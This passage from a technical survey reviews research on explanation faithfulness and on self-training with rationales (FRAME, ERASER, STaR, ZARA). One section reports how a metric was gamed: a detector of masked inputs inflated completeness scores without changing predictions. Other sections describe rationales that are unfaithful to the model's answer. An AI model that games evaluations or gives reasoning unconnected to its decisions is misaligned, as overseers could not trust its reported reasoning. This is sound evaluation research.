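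The measure of rationale quality also weakens the noise test. Noisy models often produced answers too garbled to simulate, so Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how much a rationale helped a simulator predict the correct answer instead of the model's own. When noise leads the model to give a wrong answer with a rationale that supports it, the rationale's score falls along with the model's accuracy. The measure itself therefore produces some of the agreement between the two. Even without noise, the model's rationales scored −6.2 on version 1.0 of CoS-E, compared with 21.3 for human ones, and Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that bad rationales and wrong answers can both lower the score. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against using correct labels in tests of faithfulness, because a model's mistakes need explaining too.

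Both tests also describe a model's behaviour across a dataset and cannot show whether any particular rationale belongs to its answer. Later tests insert a word that changes the answer and check whether the rationale mentions that word.

### Testing the measures

With no known values of faithfulness to compare against, nobody could say whether these measures worked. In FRAME, Chan and colleagues got around this by using the model's own answer as its rationale. Nothing could be more consistent with the answer, so they knew what score to expect. They set three requirements for a good measure:

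- The repeated answer should score higher than any other rationale.
- Rewording it should hardly affect the score, while changing its meaning should affect the score a great deal.
- Its score should not depend on how good the model is at the task. They varied the amount of training data, the share of wrong labels in it and the model's size, and compared items the model got right with items it got wrong.

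Chan and colleagues applied these requirements to four versions of simulatability, each with a different simulator. The first used the model itself. The second, from the tests of Wiegreffe and colleagues, used pretrained simulators that learned to predict the correct answers. The third, close to that of Hase and colleagues, used pretrained simulators that learned to predict the model's answers. The fourth, which Chan and colleagues added, used simulators that had no pretraining and learned only from the model's answers. All figures are in percentage points.

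| Simulator | Score of repeated answer, e-SNLI | Score of repeated answer, CoS-E 1.0 | Change when meaning changes, CoS-E 1.0 | Gap between right and wrong items, e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | −7.3 | −34.4 | 26.9 | 6.8 |
| Pretrained, predicts correct answers | −1.7 | 17.9 | 83.1 | 20.2 |
| Pretrained, predicts model's answers | 9.1 | 18.6 | 15.1 | 33.0 |
| Not pretrained, predicts model's answers | 54.8 | 23.8 | 26.2 | 1.9 |

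None of the three existing or baseline versions met all the requirements. The model itself works poorly as a simulator because it always matches its own answer without a rationale, so adding one can only make the match worse. On e-SNLI, its score changed by 11.8 points when the wording changed and 12.5 when the meaning changed, so it barely distinguished between the two. The simulators that predicted correct answers responded most strongly to changes in meaning on CoS-E, but their scores varied with the model's performance. The scores of the pretrained simulators that predicted the model's answers also varied with its performance, and on e-SNLI they changed by only 5.2 points when the meaning changed.

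Chan and colleagues blame pretraining, which lets a simulator guess many answers from the input alone, so the rationale can add little. Their own version did best on the first and third requirements but fell well behind on the second for CoS-E.

But its score on e-SNLI is high partly because the simulator does so poorly without the rationale. A simulator can match at most 100% of answers, so a gain of 54.8 points means that it matched at most 45.2% without the rationale. Using such a simulator to test faithfulness also requires assuming that it reasons much as the model does, and Chan and colleagues concede that removing pretraining may weaken this assumption.

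They repeated part of the experiment with five people and 50 questions from CoS-E. To keep the participants from using their knowledge of English, they replaced every letter with the next one in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". The repeated answer scored 71.6 with the enciphered text and 51.6 with ordinary English, in line with the results for simulators.

FRAME's first requirement gives the highest score to rationales that just repeat the answer, the kind Hase and colleagues wanted to discount. If every rationale does this, all items leak and the corrected score is undefined, because there is no non-leaking group to average. Chan and colleagues conclude that evaluation has to move beyond consistency between rationale and answer. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) takes a step in that direction by editing knowledge stored in a model to create pairs of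 faithful and unfaithful explanations, then checking whether a measure scores the faithful one higher.

Large language models have since become popular as simulators, and they have similar problems. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, showed such simulators examples of a classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and had them predict its output on new items. Explanations of several kinds, including rationales, usually made only a small difference. Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, the simulators already matched the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would have matched it only 50% of the time. To reach 70%, the simulators must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's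 mistakes without reading any explanation.

An obvious remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the simulator has to learn what they mean. When Poché and colleagues did this, the highest-scoring explanation was just a list of the class behind each label, with no information about how the classifier works. They recommend including such a list as a baseline whenever class names are hidden.

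## Learning from a few explained examples, 2021

Earlier models that generated rationales had needed a great deal of annotation. WT5 could learn to explain from only 100 explanations, but it also trained on every label in e-SNLI. In 2021, two groups tried to train models with few explanations and few labels. In *Self-training with Few-shot Rationalization*, Bhat, Sordoni and Mukherjee (2021) trained a model on 100 annotated examples per class, then used it to annotate the rest of the data for training the next model. Their explanations are highlighted parts of the input rather than free text. Marasović and colleagues used free-text explanations and relied on what larger models had learned in pretraining.

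### Sufficiency and completeness

The training method of Bhat and colleagues depends on a definition of a good highlight. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, had defined one by three conditions. Let X be the input, R the highlighted words, Rᶜ the remaining words and Y the label, and let zᵢ be 1 if word i is highlighted and 0 if it isn't:

Sufficiency: p(Y | R) = p(Y | X)

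Completeness: H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h

Compactness: Σ zᵢ ≤ s and Σ |zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁| ≤ c

Sufficiency means that the highlighted words alone support the same prediction as the whole text. Completeness, which Yu and colleagues call comprehensiveness, means that the label's entropy H, a measure of uncertainty, is at least h higher given only the remaining words. Compactness limits the highlight to at most s words and at most c switches between highlighted and unhighlighted text. Without this limit, the whole text would count as a perfect highlight.

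Completeness is required to prevent highlights that merely encode the label. Suppose one network chooses the highlight and a second predicts the label from it. The first network could highlight the opening word of every negative review and the closing word of every positive one. The second would soon learn this code and predict the label perfectly from a single word. The highlight would be sufficient and compact but would explain nothing. It fails on completeness because all the real evidence is still in the unhighlighted text.

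DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned sufficiency and completeness into scores for a model that has already finished training. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people highlighted the evidence for each label. If m(…) is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction, the scores are:

Sufficiency score = m(whole text) − m(highlight alone), where lower is better

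Completeness score = m(whole text) − m(text without the highlight), where higher is better

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model is 70% confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive. Removing the highlighted words lowers its confidence to 40%, so the completeness score is 0.3.

The highlights that do best on these scores aren't always the ones people would choose. On movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared highlights based on attention, the weights a network gives to different words, with highlights from LIME, a method that alters the text repeatedly and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. Attention's highlights were more plausible, as measured by agreement with human highlights (0.42 against 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement), but LIME's were more faithful,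 as measured by the completeness score (0.19 against 0.13).

### One round of self-training

Bhat and colleagues used BERT with two output layers on top of one shared encoder. One layer predicts the label, and the other decides for each token whether to highlight it. In the first phase of a round, this model is the teacher and trains on the annotated examples with the loss

L = − log p_T(y | x) − Σⱼ log p_T(rⱼ | x)

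Here y is the correct label, and rⱼ is 1 if the annotators highlighted token j and 0 if they didn't. The teacher then predicts a label ŷ and a highlight r̂ for each unlabelled text u. In the second phase, a student of the same size trains on these pseudo-labels. Its loss is the sum of four parts:

- Imitation: − w · log p_S(ŷ | u) − Σⱼ wⱼ · log p_S(r̂ⱼ | u). The student learns to give the teacher's label and highlight. The weights w and wⱼ are proportional to the teacher's confidence, so doubtful pseudo-labels count for less.
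- Sufficiency: − log p_S(ŷ | highlighted tokens only). The student has to reach the teacher's label from the teacher's highlight alone.
- Completeness: − H(p_S(y | all other tokens)). The student should be as uncertain as possible when it can't see the highlight. The minus sign makes high uncertainty reduce the loss.
- Coherence: Σⱼ rⱼ + Σⱼ |rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁|, where r is the student's own highlight. This penalizes long and scattered highlights, as the similar terms in RExC do.

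One of the movie reviews contains the sentence "One thing you need to know is I really hated this movie." With invented numbers for the teacher's predictions, a round would go like this:

1. The teacher trains on 200 annotated reviews, 100 positive and 100 negative.
2. It reads the new review, predicts "negative" with a probability of 0.9, and highlights "really hated this movie".
3. The weights within a batch add up to one. If the only other review in the batch had a confidence of 0.6, this review's label would get a weight of 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 and the other's 0.4. The real batches held eight texts.
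4. The student reads the full review and learns to predict "negative" and the same four highlighted words.
5. It reads a version in which a mask symbol replaces everything except those four words, and learns to predict "negative" from that too.
6. It reads the opposite version, with only the four words masked, and learns to give both labels a probability of 0.5.
7. If the student also highlights these four words, its coherence loss is 4 + 2 = 6, for four words and two switches. Four isolated words would cost 4 + 8 = 12.
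8. After training on all the unlabelled reviews, the student's weights replace the teacher's, and the next round begins at step 1.

Reusing the annotated reviews in every round worked better than using them only at the start, because it kept the pseudo-labels from drifting away from the original task.

The finished model generates its label and highlight in parallel, so neither depends on the other. Bhat and colleagues count this as an advantage over pipelines, because the model reads the full text and a bad highlight can't spoil its answer. When trained on all of e-SNLI, a pipeline that answered from highlights alone had an F1 score of 73, while BERT reading the full text had 90. But this independence also means that the highlight may have played no part in the answer.

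The sufficiency and completeness losses, which were meant to connect the two, do so loosely. Both formulas hold the teacher's highlight fixed, so training changes how the student responds to masked text and can affect the student's own highlights only indirectly, through the shared encoder. If the teacher had highlighted the wrong words, the student could still lower both losses by learning to predict "negative" from those words and to be uncertain about the rest, even if the rest included "hated".

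Hsia and colleagues showed that a model's completeness score can be raised without changing its predictions or highlights for full texts. Masked text is easy to recognize, so they trained a detector to tell whether an input was a full text, a highlight alone or a text with its highlight removed. Their system returned the original model's prediction for full texts, but reported a confidence of 1 for highlights alone and 0 for the leftover text. On movie reviews, this raised the completeness score of attention highlights from 0.18 to 0.89. Even randomly chosen highlights scored 0.65 with this method, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it. A student trained with the completeness loss could get a high score in much the same way, so the score would be poor evidence that its highlights were faithful.

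Bhat and colleagues did not report these scores. They compared the model's highlights with human ones, which measures plausibility.

### What the highlights contributed

They tested the method on five of ERASER's datasets: e-SNLI, the movie reviews, FEVER (whether a text supports or refutes a claim), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and Evidence Inference (whether a treatment in a clinical trial increased, decreased or did not significantly change an outcome). The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall. For highlights, precision is the share of the model's highlighted tokens that annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the annotators' tokens that the model found. All columns except "All data" use 100 annotated examples per class.

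| | Answers: labels only | Answers: labels and highlights | Answers: full method | Answers: all data, with highlights | Highlights: before self-training | Highlights: full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 82 | 82 | 86 | 93 | 18 | 21 |
| e-SNLI | 59 | 61 | 67 | 90 | 5 | 15 |
| FEVER | 69 | 70 | 74 | 91 | 15 | 51 |
| BoolQ | 52 | 56 | 61 | 65 | 16 | 18 |
| Evidence Inference | 41 | 41 | 43 | 54 | 30 | 19 |
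| Average | 61 | 62 | 66 | 79 | – | – |

Adding human highlights to the labels raised the average answer score by only one point. It made little difference with more data either. With a quarter of the training data, the average was 72 with or without highlights. With all the data, highlights raised the average from 77 to 79.

The other four points came from the full method, which adds unlabelled text, confidence weights and the new losses all at once. Bhat and colleagues didn't run self-training on labels alone, so their results cannot fully separate the effect of explanations from that of self-training. Their ablations, in which they left out parts of the method, give a partial answer. They ran these on texts cut to 128 tokens, which is why the scores for movie reviews are lower here:

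| Version | Movies | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher only | 67 | 56 |
| Self-training with the sufficiency loss | 69 | 61 |
| The same, with confidence weights for labels | 70 | 65 |
| Full method without confidence weights | 71 | 65 |
| Full method without the coherence loss | 73 | 66 |
| Full method | 75 | 67 |

On e-SNLI, the first two additions account for nine of the eleven points gained. Four came from weighting the labels by confidence, which doesn't involve highlights, and five came from pseudo-labels and the sufficiency loss together. The remaining parts of the method added only two points, so ordinary self-training probably explains most of the improvement. On movie reviews, these remaining parts added five points, but the test set has only 200 reviews, so a point is about two reviews, and Bhat and colleagues give no margins of error. The evidence that highlights help is somewhat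 stronger on movie reviews than on e-SNLI, but still weak.

In a separate test without unlabelled text, the sufficiency and completeness losses made better use of human highlights than an earlier method that spreads the model's attention evenly over the highlighted words. So the losses may be a good way to use highlights, even if the highlights add little.

The quality of the highlights was erratic. On FEVER, self-training raised their score from 15 to 51, but the score was only 39 with a quarter of the training data (roughly 24,500 examples instead of 200). People's highlights scored 87 when DeYoung and colleagues compared them on a small sample. On Evidence Inference, self-training lowered the score from 30 to 19, and with a quarter of the data it was 9.

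One likely cause is the length of the articles in Evidence Inference, which average 4,761 tokens according to DeYoung and colleagues. The model of Bhat and colleagues read at most 512 tokens, so the passage with the evidence was often missing. The teacher could then only highlight something else, which the student learned to imitate. A fully trained pipeline that examined articles sentence by sentence scored 71 for its answers, compared with 54 for BERT. But length can't be the whole explanation, because BoolQ's documents average 3,583 tokens and their highlights did not get worse.

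Answer accuracy settled after 12 to 15 rounds, but on most datasets the highlights began to deteriorate after 10, as errors in the pseudo-labels accumulated. Bhat and colleagues therefore recommend stopping early, based on how well the model predicts highlights in a validation set. This weakens the claim that the method needs few annotations, because the validation highlights must be annotated too. They list the ordinary validation sets, with about 9,800 pairs for e-SNLI. If they used these in full, they needed far more annotated pairs to choose when to stop than the 300 they used for training.

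### Free text from 48 examples

Marasović and colleagues called their four-task benchmark FEB, for Few Explanations Benchmark. They left out CoS-E because its explanations were too noisy and instead used ECQA, a newer set of explanations for the same kind of question. Results from so few examples depend heavily on which examples are chosen, so for each task they drew 60 random splits, each with 48 examples for training and 350 for evaluation, and averaged the results. They chose 48 because in early trials that was enough to bring models at least slightly above chance on all four tasks. For every task except ECQA, each training set had equal numbers of every label, such as 16 per label for e-SNLI.

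All their models used the answer-first order, with outputs of the form "[answer] because [explanation]". What they varied was the input. They reasoned that a model would learn faster from examples that resembled its earlier training, and T5's earlier training had included filling in blanks, several classification tasks and answering questions. They compared a prompt format based on each. One ComVE item pairs a stove that someone cleaned with a cleaner with a stove that someone cleaned with a mop, and the second is supposed to be the nonsensical one:

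| Format | Text added to the two sentences | Text the model generates |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks | It is ___ that choice2 is less common because ___ | "True" for the first blank, the rationale for the second |
| Most similar T5 task | Less common is choice2 | True because a mop is too large to clean the stove |
| Question | what is more nonsensical? | choice2 because a mop is too large to clean the stove |

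Average accuracy over the four tasks was 54.1% with blanks, 59.6% with the most similar T5 task and 62.8% with questions. Marasović and colleagues recommend the question format, but they tested it with UnifiedQA, a version of T5 with extra training on question answering, and the other two formats with plain T5. In their appendix, plain T5 with questions averages 59.0%, slightly below the most similar T5 task. So the advantage came from the extra training, at least in combination with the format, and most of it came from ComVE, where UnifiedQA scored 67.3% and plain T5 scored 54.5%.

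Small changes in wording greatly affected UnifiedQA's accuracy on e-SNLI. Leaving out the words "premise:" and "hypothesis:" before the two sentences lowered it from 75.0% to 40.7%. Starting the question with "is" instead of "what is" lowered it to 66.6%, and listing the possible labels lowered it to 69.3%.

On e-SNLI, plain T5 did best when the input used the format of the most similar task from its earlier training. With 220 million parameters and 48 examples, it reached 79.2%, while Bhat and colleagues' BERT model scored 67 after training on 300 annotated pairs and all the unlabelled ones. The two measures are not identical, but the gap is large. T5 had already trained on the labelled pairs of MultiNLI, so it could largely do the task before it learned from the 48 examples to explain its answers.

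### Model size and plausibility

For the main results, Marasović and colleagues used plain T5 for e-SNLI and UnifiedQA for the other tasks, each in three sizes, and they also tested GPT-3. They asked crowdworkers whether each rationale justified the answer and scored "yes" as 1, "weak yes" as 2/3, "weak no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0. For each model and task, three people rated each of 360 rationales. The table gives the average ratings out of 100, with accuracy in parentheses.

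| | 220 million | 770 million | 2.8 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 16.7 (79.2%) | 32.7 (84.8%) | 41.6 (87.4%) | 42.4 (65.4%) | 77.4 |
| ECQA | 25.5 (41.4%) | 30.3 (57.2%) | 34.2 (65.9%) | 45.1 (60.6%) | 70.9 |
| ComVE | 13.8 (67.3%) | 25.6 (81.3%) | 33.4 (89.0%) | 42.2 (74.0%) | 77.2 |
| SBIC | 58.0 (67.5%) | 61.8 (71.1%) | 64.2 (71.7%) | 72.7 (74.2%) | 79.8 |
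| SBIC, offensive posts only | 21.4 | 27.2 | 33.8 | 52.6 | 64.9 |

Across the four tasks, GPT-3's rationales received an average rating of 51 and human ones 76. These ratings are not percentages of good rationales. SBIC's fixed rationale for inoffensive posts inflates the averages. Counting only SBIC's offensive posts lowers the average from 51 to about 46 for GPT-3, from 43 to 36 for the 2.8-billion-parameter models, and from 76 to about 73 for humans.

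Larger models wrote much more plausible rationales, even when accuracy rose only modestly. On e-SNLI, going from 220 million to 2.8 billion parameters raised accuracy by 8 points and plausibility by 25. BERTScore, the automatic measure that Marasović and colleagues used, showed almost none of the extra gain in plausibility. It compares a generated rationale with the human one, and they set it to zero whenever the answer was wrong. On e-SNLI, the score was about 0.9 times the accuracy for all three sizes of T5, so it added hardly any information about the rationales.

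GPT-3 gave the most plausible rationales on every task, although its lead on e-SNLI was too small to mean much. But it answered fewer questions correctly than the 2.8-billion-parameter models on all tasks except SBIC. Crowdworkers rated only rationales for correct answers, so they saw a different set of items for each model, and GPT-3's may have been easier. Testing a single prompt cost $1,050, so Marasović and colleagues evaluated GPT-3 on only 18 examples per split and didn't search for a good prompt, which put it at a disadvantage.

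Entailments were the hardest to explain. GPT-3 scored 66.0 on neutral pairs but only 27.1 on entailments. The 2.8-billion-parameter T5 also scored 27.1 on entailments, no better than the 770-million-parameter version. Human rationales for entailments scored 63.5, lower than those for the other labels, which is consistent with the high error rate that Camburu and colleagues had found in them. The problem may come from the examples themselves.

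On some tasks, the raters also disagreed about what counts as a good rationale. For GPT-3's rationales on ECQA, their agreement was 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 on ComVE. This low agreement makes GPT-3's 11-point lead over the 2.8-billion-parameter model on ECQA less certain.

GPT-3's average comes from one 2021 model with one untuned prompt, so it is not an upper bound for later models. Later work on FEB has also tried to improve small models by self-training. *ZARA* (2023) found that raters' judgments of plausibility were a strong signal of whether a small model's answer was correct. FEB's own ratings could not show this because they excluded wrong answers. *ZARA* then used plausibility to select generated answers and rationales for further training. Other researchers extended the teacher-student method to free text, with one teacher for answers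 and another for rationales.

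## Self-training on generated rationales, 2022 to 2023

A model that has learned to explain from a few dozen examples can generate rationales for thousands of other inputs, and researchers can then train it on them. But many of those rationales will be wrong, and a model trained on its own mistakes tends to repeat them. Three groups tried to solve this problem in 2022 and 2023, and their methods depended on what data they assumed they would have.

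*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had the correct answer to every training question and kept a rationale only if it led to that answer. *ZARA* had no answers for its new inputs, so it used other models to judge whether each rationale supported the answer that came with it. Veerubhotla and colleagues, who also had no answers for their new inputs, kept everything their models generated but, like Bhat and colleagues, gave less weight to low-confidence outputs.

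| | STaR | ZARA | Dual teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained examples | 10 (CommonsenseQA) | 48 per task | 100 per class |
| Other data | Correct answers to all training questions | 350 unlabelled inputs per split | The rest of the training set, without labels |
| Order | Rationale-first | Answer-first | Answer-first |
| Filter | Is the answer correct? | Does the rationale support the answer? | None, only confidence weights |
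| Model size | 6 billion | 220 million to 2.8 billion | 220 million |

### STaR: keeping what leads to the right answer

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a publicly available model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a round of their method goes like this:

1. Put 10 explained questions in front of each of the 9,741 training questions, and have the model generate a rationale and then an answer.
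2. Keep the rationale if the answer is correct.
3. For each question the model got wrong, write "CORRECT" next to the right option and have the model try again. Keep the new rationale if it ends in the right answer.
4. Remove the hint from the question, so that the model seems to have found the answer unaided.
5. Fine-tune the original GPT-J on all the rationales kept in this round.
6. Start the next round with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy levels off.

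Without step 3, the model would learn only from questions it could already answer, and would stop improving once it solved no new ones. In this step, which Zelikman and colleagues call "rationalization", the model uses the hint to generate an answer-conditioned rationale.

They also relate the method to reinforcement learning. Suppose the model earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If ôᵢ and êᵢ are the answer and rationale it generates for question i, and oᵢ is the correct answer, the expected total reward J and its gradient are

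J = Σᵢ E[1(ôᵢ = oᵢ)]

∇J = Σᵢ E[1(ôᵢ = oᵢ) · ∇ log P(ôᵢ, êᵢ | xᵢ)]

The gradient is the direction in which to change the weights. Outputs with wrong answers contribute nothing to it, which corresponds to the filter in step 2. When an answer is correct, the update makes its rationale more probable, whether the reasoning is sound or absurd. STaR only approximates this gradient, because it generates a single low-randomness output per question and takes many training steps on the same batch.

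The accuracies on CommonsenseQA were as follows:

| Model | Accuracy | Share of training set used |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, prompted with answers only | 20.9% | about 0 |
| GPT-J, prompted with rationales | 36.6% | about 0 |
| LaMDA (137 billion), prompted with rationales | 55.6% | about 0 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers | 60.0% | 100% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 69.7% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 86.7% |
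| GPT-3, fine-tuned on answers | 73.0% | 100% |

STaR nearly matched a model 30 times larger, but its gain depended heavily on including the 10 explained questions from the prompt in the fine-tuning examples, as in the STaR rows above. When Zelikman and colleagues left these questions out, STaR scored 60.9% without hints, barely better than fine-tuning on answers alone, and 69.9% with hints. Hints therefore added nine points when the questions were left out and less than four when they were included.

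They also tested the method on adding two numbers of up to five digits, with the model writing out each carry. After 16 rounds it got 89.5% of the sums right, while a model trained on 10,000 sums without the working got 76.3%. With hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from less than 1% to 32% after one round. Without hints, the model mostly had to master one length before it could learn the next.

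On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, STaR scored 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for fine-tuning on answers. The hints made little difference there because they added only 0.5% of the training set.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

The filter works well for sums, because a mistake in the working nearly always produces a wrong total. It is less reliable for CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options and a fifth of random guesses are right. To estimate the effect roughly, suppose GPT-J's initial 36.6% accuracy came from reasoning soundly about some questions and guessing at random on the rest. It would then have answered about 21% of the questions correctly by reasoning and another 16% by guessing, so about 43% of the rationales kept in the first round would have accompanied a lucky guess. With two options and the same ability, the share would be about 66%. Zelikman and colleagues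 say their method picks up many poor rationales on yes-or-no decisions, and they leave open how to filter these out.

Some of the bad rationales are easy to recognize. One question was where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run up to its home. The model gave the correct answer, a tree, but its rationale was that "Squirrels are not small dogs". For another question, the rationale for the answer "increased knowledge" was that learning about science "would increase knowledge".

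As an alternative to hints, generating more attempts per question through more random sampling produced more correct answers with incorrect reasoning. On arithmetic problems, the written working eventually became meaningless.

*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) found the same weakness in logic problems, where guesses often succeed. Training on every rationale that reached the right answer did not meaningfully improve performance. With LogicGuide, a tool for certifying the reasoning, accuracy rose from 72% to 80% after one round of training on correct solutions, although some of those solutions still ended in a guess.

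Later methods have mostly kept STaR's filter. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) observes that several well-known successors still accept solutions mainly for their final answers, and it adds an automatic check of the steps. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that this kind of training often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

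The rationales became more convincing with training. Zelikman and colleagues took 50 questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training and had 20 crowdworkers rank the rationales for a sample of them. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the rationale from after training above the one from before. They were also 74% more likely to prefer it to the human rationale from CoS-E, but the CoS-E rationales were poor. In the newer version of the dataset, the explanation "Rivers flow trough valleys" appears more than 400 times.

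Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that the rationales may not be faithful. A model could settle on an answer first and then write a rationale to justify it, and the filter would not detect this. As evidence that the rationales influence the answers, they note that STaR outperforms fine-tuning on answers. This is only suggestive, because training on rationales can improve a model's answers even if the model hardly uses the rationale it has just written.

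In one of their examples, the answer does not follow from the rationale. Billy is waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the options for where he is include an airport and a train station. The model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport and concluded, "Therefore, the answer is train station." The training data in these experiments included hints, and the model had apparently learned that the hinted answer, in this case the train station, was always right. The filter would have kept this rationale because the answer was correct.

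*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) later tested for early decisions in a model that had learned medical reasoning by distillation rather than from its own outputs. It cut each chain of thought short after every step, added "The answer is (" and read off the probabilities of the four options. Before any reasoning, the model gave its eventual answer an average probability of 0.75 before distillation and 0.64 after it. The lowest probability along the way fell from 0.69 to 0.49. Training on rationales therefore made the model less committed at the start, which counts against the simplest version of the worry. But 0.64 is still far above the 0.25 of an even guess, so the model often strongly favored its answer before it began reasoning.

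Later evidence supports the hints less than the rest of the method. They helped GPT-J, but *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that showing the answer during generation lowered student models' scores on a mathematics test by 16.2 points.

### ZARA: plausibility as a filter

When correct answers are unavailable, *ZARA* proposes keeping outputs whose rationales are plausible, on the grounds that a convincing rationale for a wrong answer should be hard to write. To check this, three students rated the plausibility of 350 rationales per task from the 2.8-billion-parameter UnifiedQA, trained on the 48 explained examples of each FEB split. The table gives the share of correct answers among items with plausible rationales and among those with implausible ones.

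| | Plausible rationale | Implausible rationale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 96.8% | 78.9% | 17.9 |
| SBIC | 91.8% | 56.4% | 35.4 |
| e-SNLI | 93.8% | 88.9% | 4.9 |
| ECQA | 77.2% | 47.6% | 29.6 |

Plausibility was a useful signal on three tasks and a weak one on e-SNLI, where the students also agreed least about what was plausible (0.36, where 0 is chance). The differences may overstate what the rationale itself reveals, because the students saw the question and the model's answer, and most of these questions need only everyday knowledge. A student who could tell that an answer was wrong would have been reluctant to call its rationale a good justification.

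Even so, nearly a quarter of the ECQA answers with plausible rationales were wrong. In one question, Danny has a plane to catch but lingers in "an object made for humans to relax in". The model answered "couch" and explained that a couch is such an object, but the correct answer was "bed". The rationale is plausible, and arguably so is the answer, but a filter based on plausibility would have added a wrong label to the training data.

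Human raters are too slow to filter training data, so ZARA turns the judgment into natural language inference. It rewrites each input, rationale and answer as a premise and a hypothesis, then has three existing inference models estimate how likely the expected relation is. One ComVE item pairs "i drove my car to the gas station" with "i drove my computer to the gas station". The model picks the computer as the more nonsensical and explains, "you can't drive a computer." The rationale becomes the premise and the chosen sentence the hypothesis:

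- Premise: you can't drive a computer.
- Hypothesis: i drove my computer to the gas station.
- Expected relation: contradiction.

If the rationale is a good reason for calling the sentence nonsensical, it should contradict the sentence. The other tasks need different templates:

| | Premise | Hypothesis | Expected relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | The post | The post is [answer] because [rationale] | Entailment |
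| e-SNLI | The original premise, followed by the rationale | The original hypothesis | The model's answer |
| ECQA | Because [rationale] | The answer of the question is [answer] | Entailment |

ZARA averages the scores of the three inference models and keeps an item if the result exceeds 0.9, or 0.8 for SBIC. It adds these items to the 48 original examples and retrains the starting model once.

A weakness of this design is that inference models treat the premise as true, so the method checks whether the rationale supports the answer but not whether the rationale is true. If the model had picked the car and explained, "you can't drive a car," the premise would still have contradicted the hypothesis, and the item could have passed. Such cases can't have been typical, because the selected answers were more accurate than randomly chosen ones on all four tasks and for all three model sizes.

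On e-SNLI, the filter is also not fully independent, because the three scoring models had trained on MultiNLI and could do the task themselves. In the guitar example, the rationale "The woman is wearing a black mesh, she is wearing black" nearly repeats the hypothesis, and almost any inference model would classify that as entailment. To a large extent, the small model is learning from stronger models that were trained on plenty of labels.

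This table gives accuracy before and after self-training:

| | 220 million | 770 million | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 67.3% → 74.1% | 81.3% → 87.2% | 89.0% → 93.7% |
| SBIC | 67.5% → 72.9% | 71.1% → 74.7% | 71.7% → 76.1% |
| e-SNLI | 75.0% → 78.0% | 84.8% → 86.0% | 87.4% → 89.5% |
| ECQA | 41.4% → 39.5% | 57.2% → 57.6% | 65.9% → 70.0% |

The introduction to *ZARA* reports gains of 3.4 to 5.1 points, but the individual results range from a loss of 1.9 to a gain of 6.8. Averaged over the four tasks, the three model sizes gained 3.3, 2.8 and 3.8 points. On e-SNLI, the smallest model still scored slightly below the 79.2% that Marasović and colleagues got from plain T5 with a better-suited prompt and no self-training.

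ECQA was the exception among the tasks. *ZARA* suggests that the smaller models forgot everyday knowledge during retraining. They also had little to learn from, since only about 13 of 350 items passed the filter for each, compared with 48 for the largest model.

There is less evidence that the rationales improved. BERTScore again rose almost exactly in step with accuracy, so it provides little additional evidence. The students rated only rationales from before self-training, so nobody checked whether the final models' rationales were more convincing.

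### Two teachers and one student

Veerubhotla and colleagues suspected that a few hundred examples were too few for one model to learn both answering and explaining. They split the work between two T5 models with 220 million parameters each, following the answer-first factorization, P(o | x) · P(e | x, o). The predictor learns P(o | x) and the rationalizer learns P(e | x, o). Because the rationalizer takes the answer as input, its encoder can relate the answer to the question before the decoder generates anything.

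1. The predictor trains on the explained examples, using only their labels, and improves through rounds of self-training on the unlabelled inputs.
2. It assigns an answer to every unlabelled input.
3. The rationalizer trains on the explained examples and goes through its own rounds of self-training, with the predictor's answers as input.
4. It generates a rationale for each of those answers.
5. A third T5 model, the student, trains on the original examples and all the pseudo-labels. It learns to generate the answer and then the rationale as one text.

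Only the student remains in use at the end. Its loss for one example is

L = λ · Σ (−log p of each answer token) + (1 − λ) · Σ (−log p of each rationale token)

The weight λ serves the same purpose as α in the first e-SNLI models. On e-SNLI, an answer averages 2 tokens and a rationale 16.8, so with equal weights the answer would account for 11% of the total weight. Setting λ to 0.8 raises the answer's share to 32%.

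The rationalizer has an extra term in its loss, the masked-label penalty:

L = − log P(e | x, o) − 0.0001 · H(e | x, masked label)

H is the model's uncertainty about each word of the rationale when mask symbols hide the answer. Because of the minus sign, higher uncertainty lowers the loss, as in the completeness loss of Bhat and colleagues. The loss is therefore higher for a rationalizer that can write "a black mesh skirt is black clothing" just as confidently without seeing the label "entailment".

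Here are the averages over e-SNLI, ComVE and ECQA:

| | Accuracy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| One model, explained examples only | 63.5% | 15.6 |
| One model, self-training with confidence weights | 68.1% | 15.1 |
| Dual teachers | 69.3% | 20.7 |
| One model, all labels and rationales | 76.8% | 21.5 |
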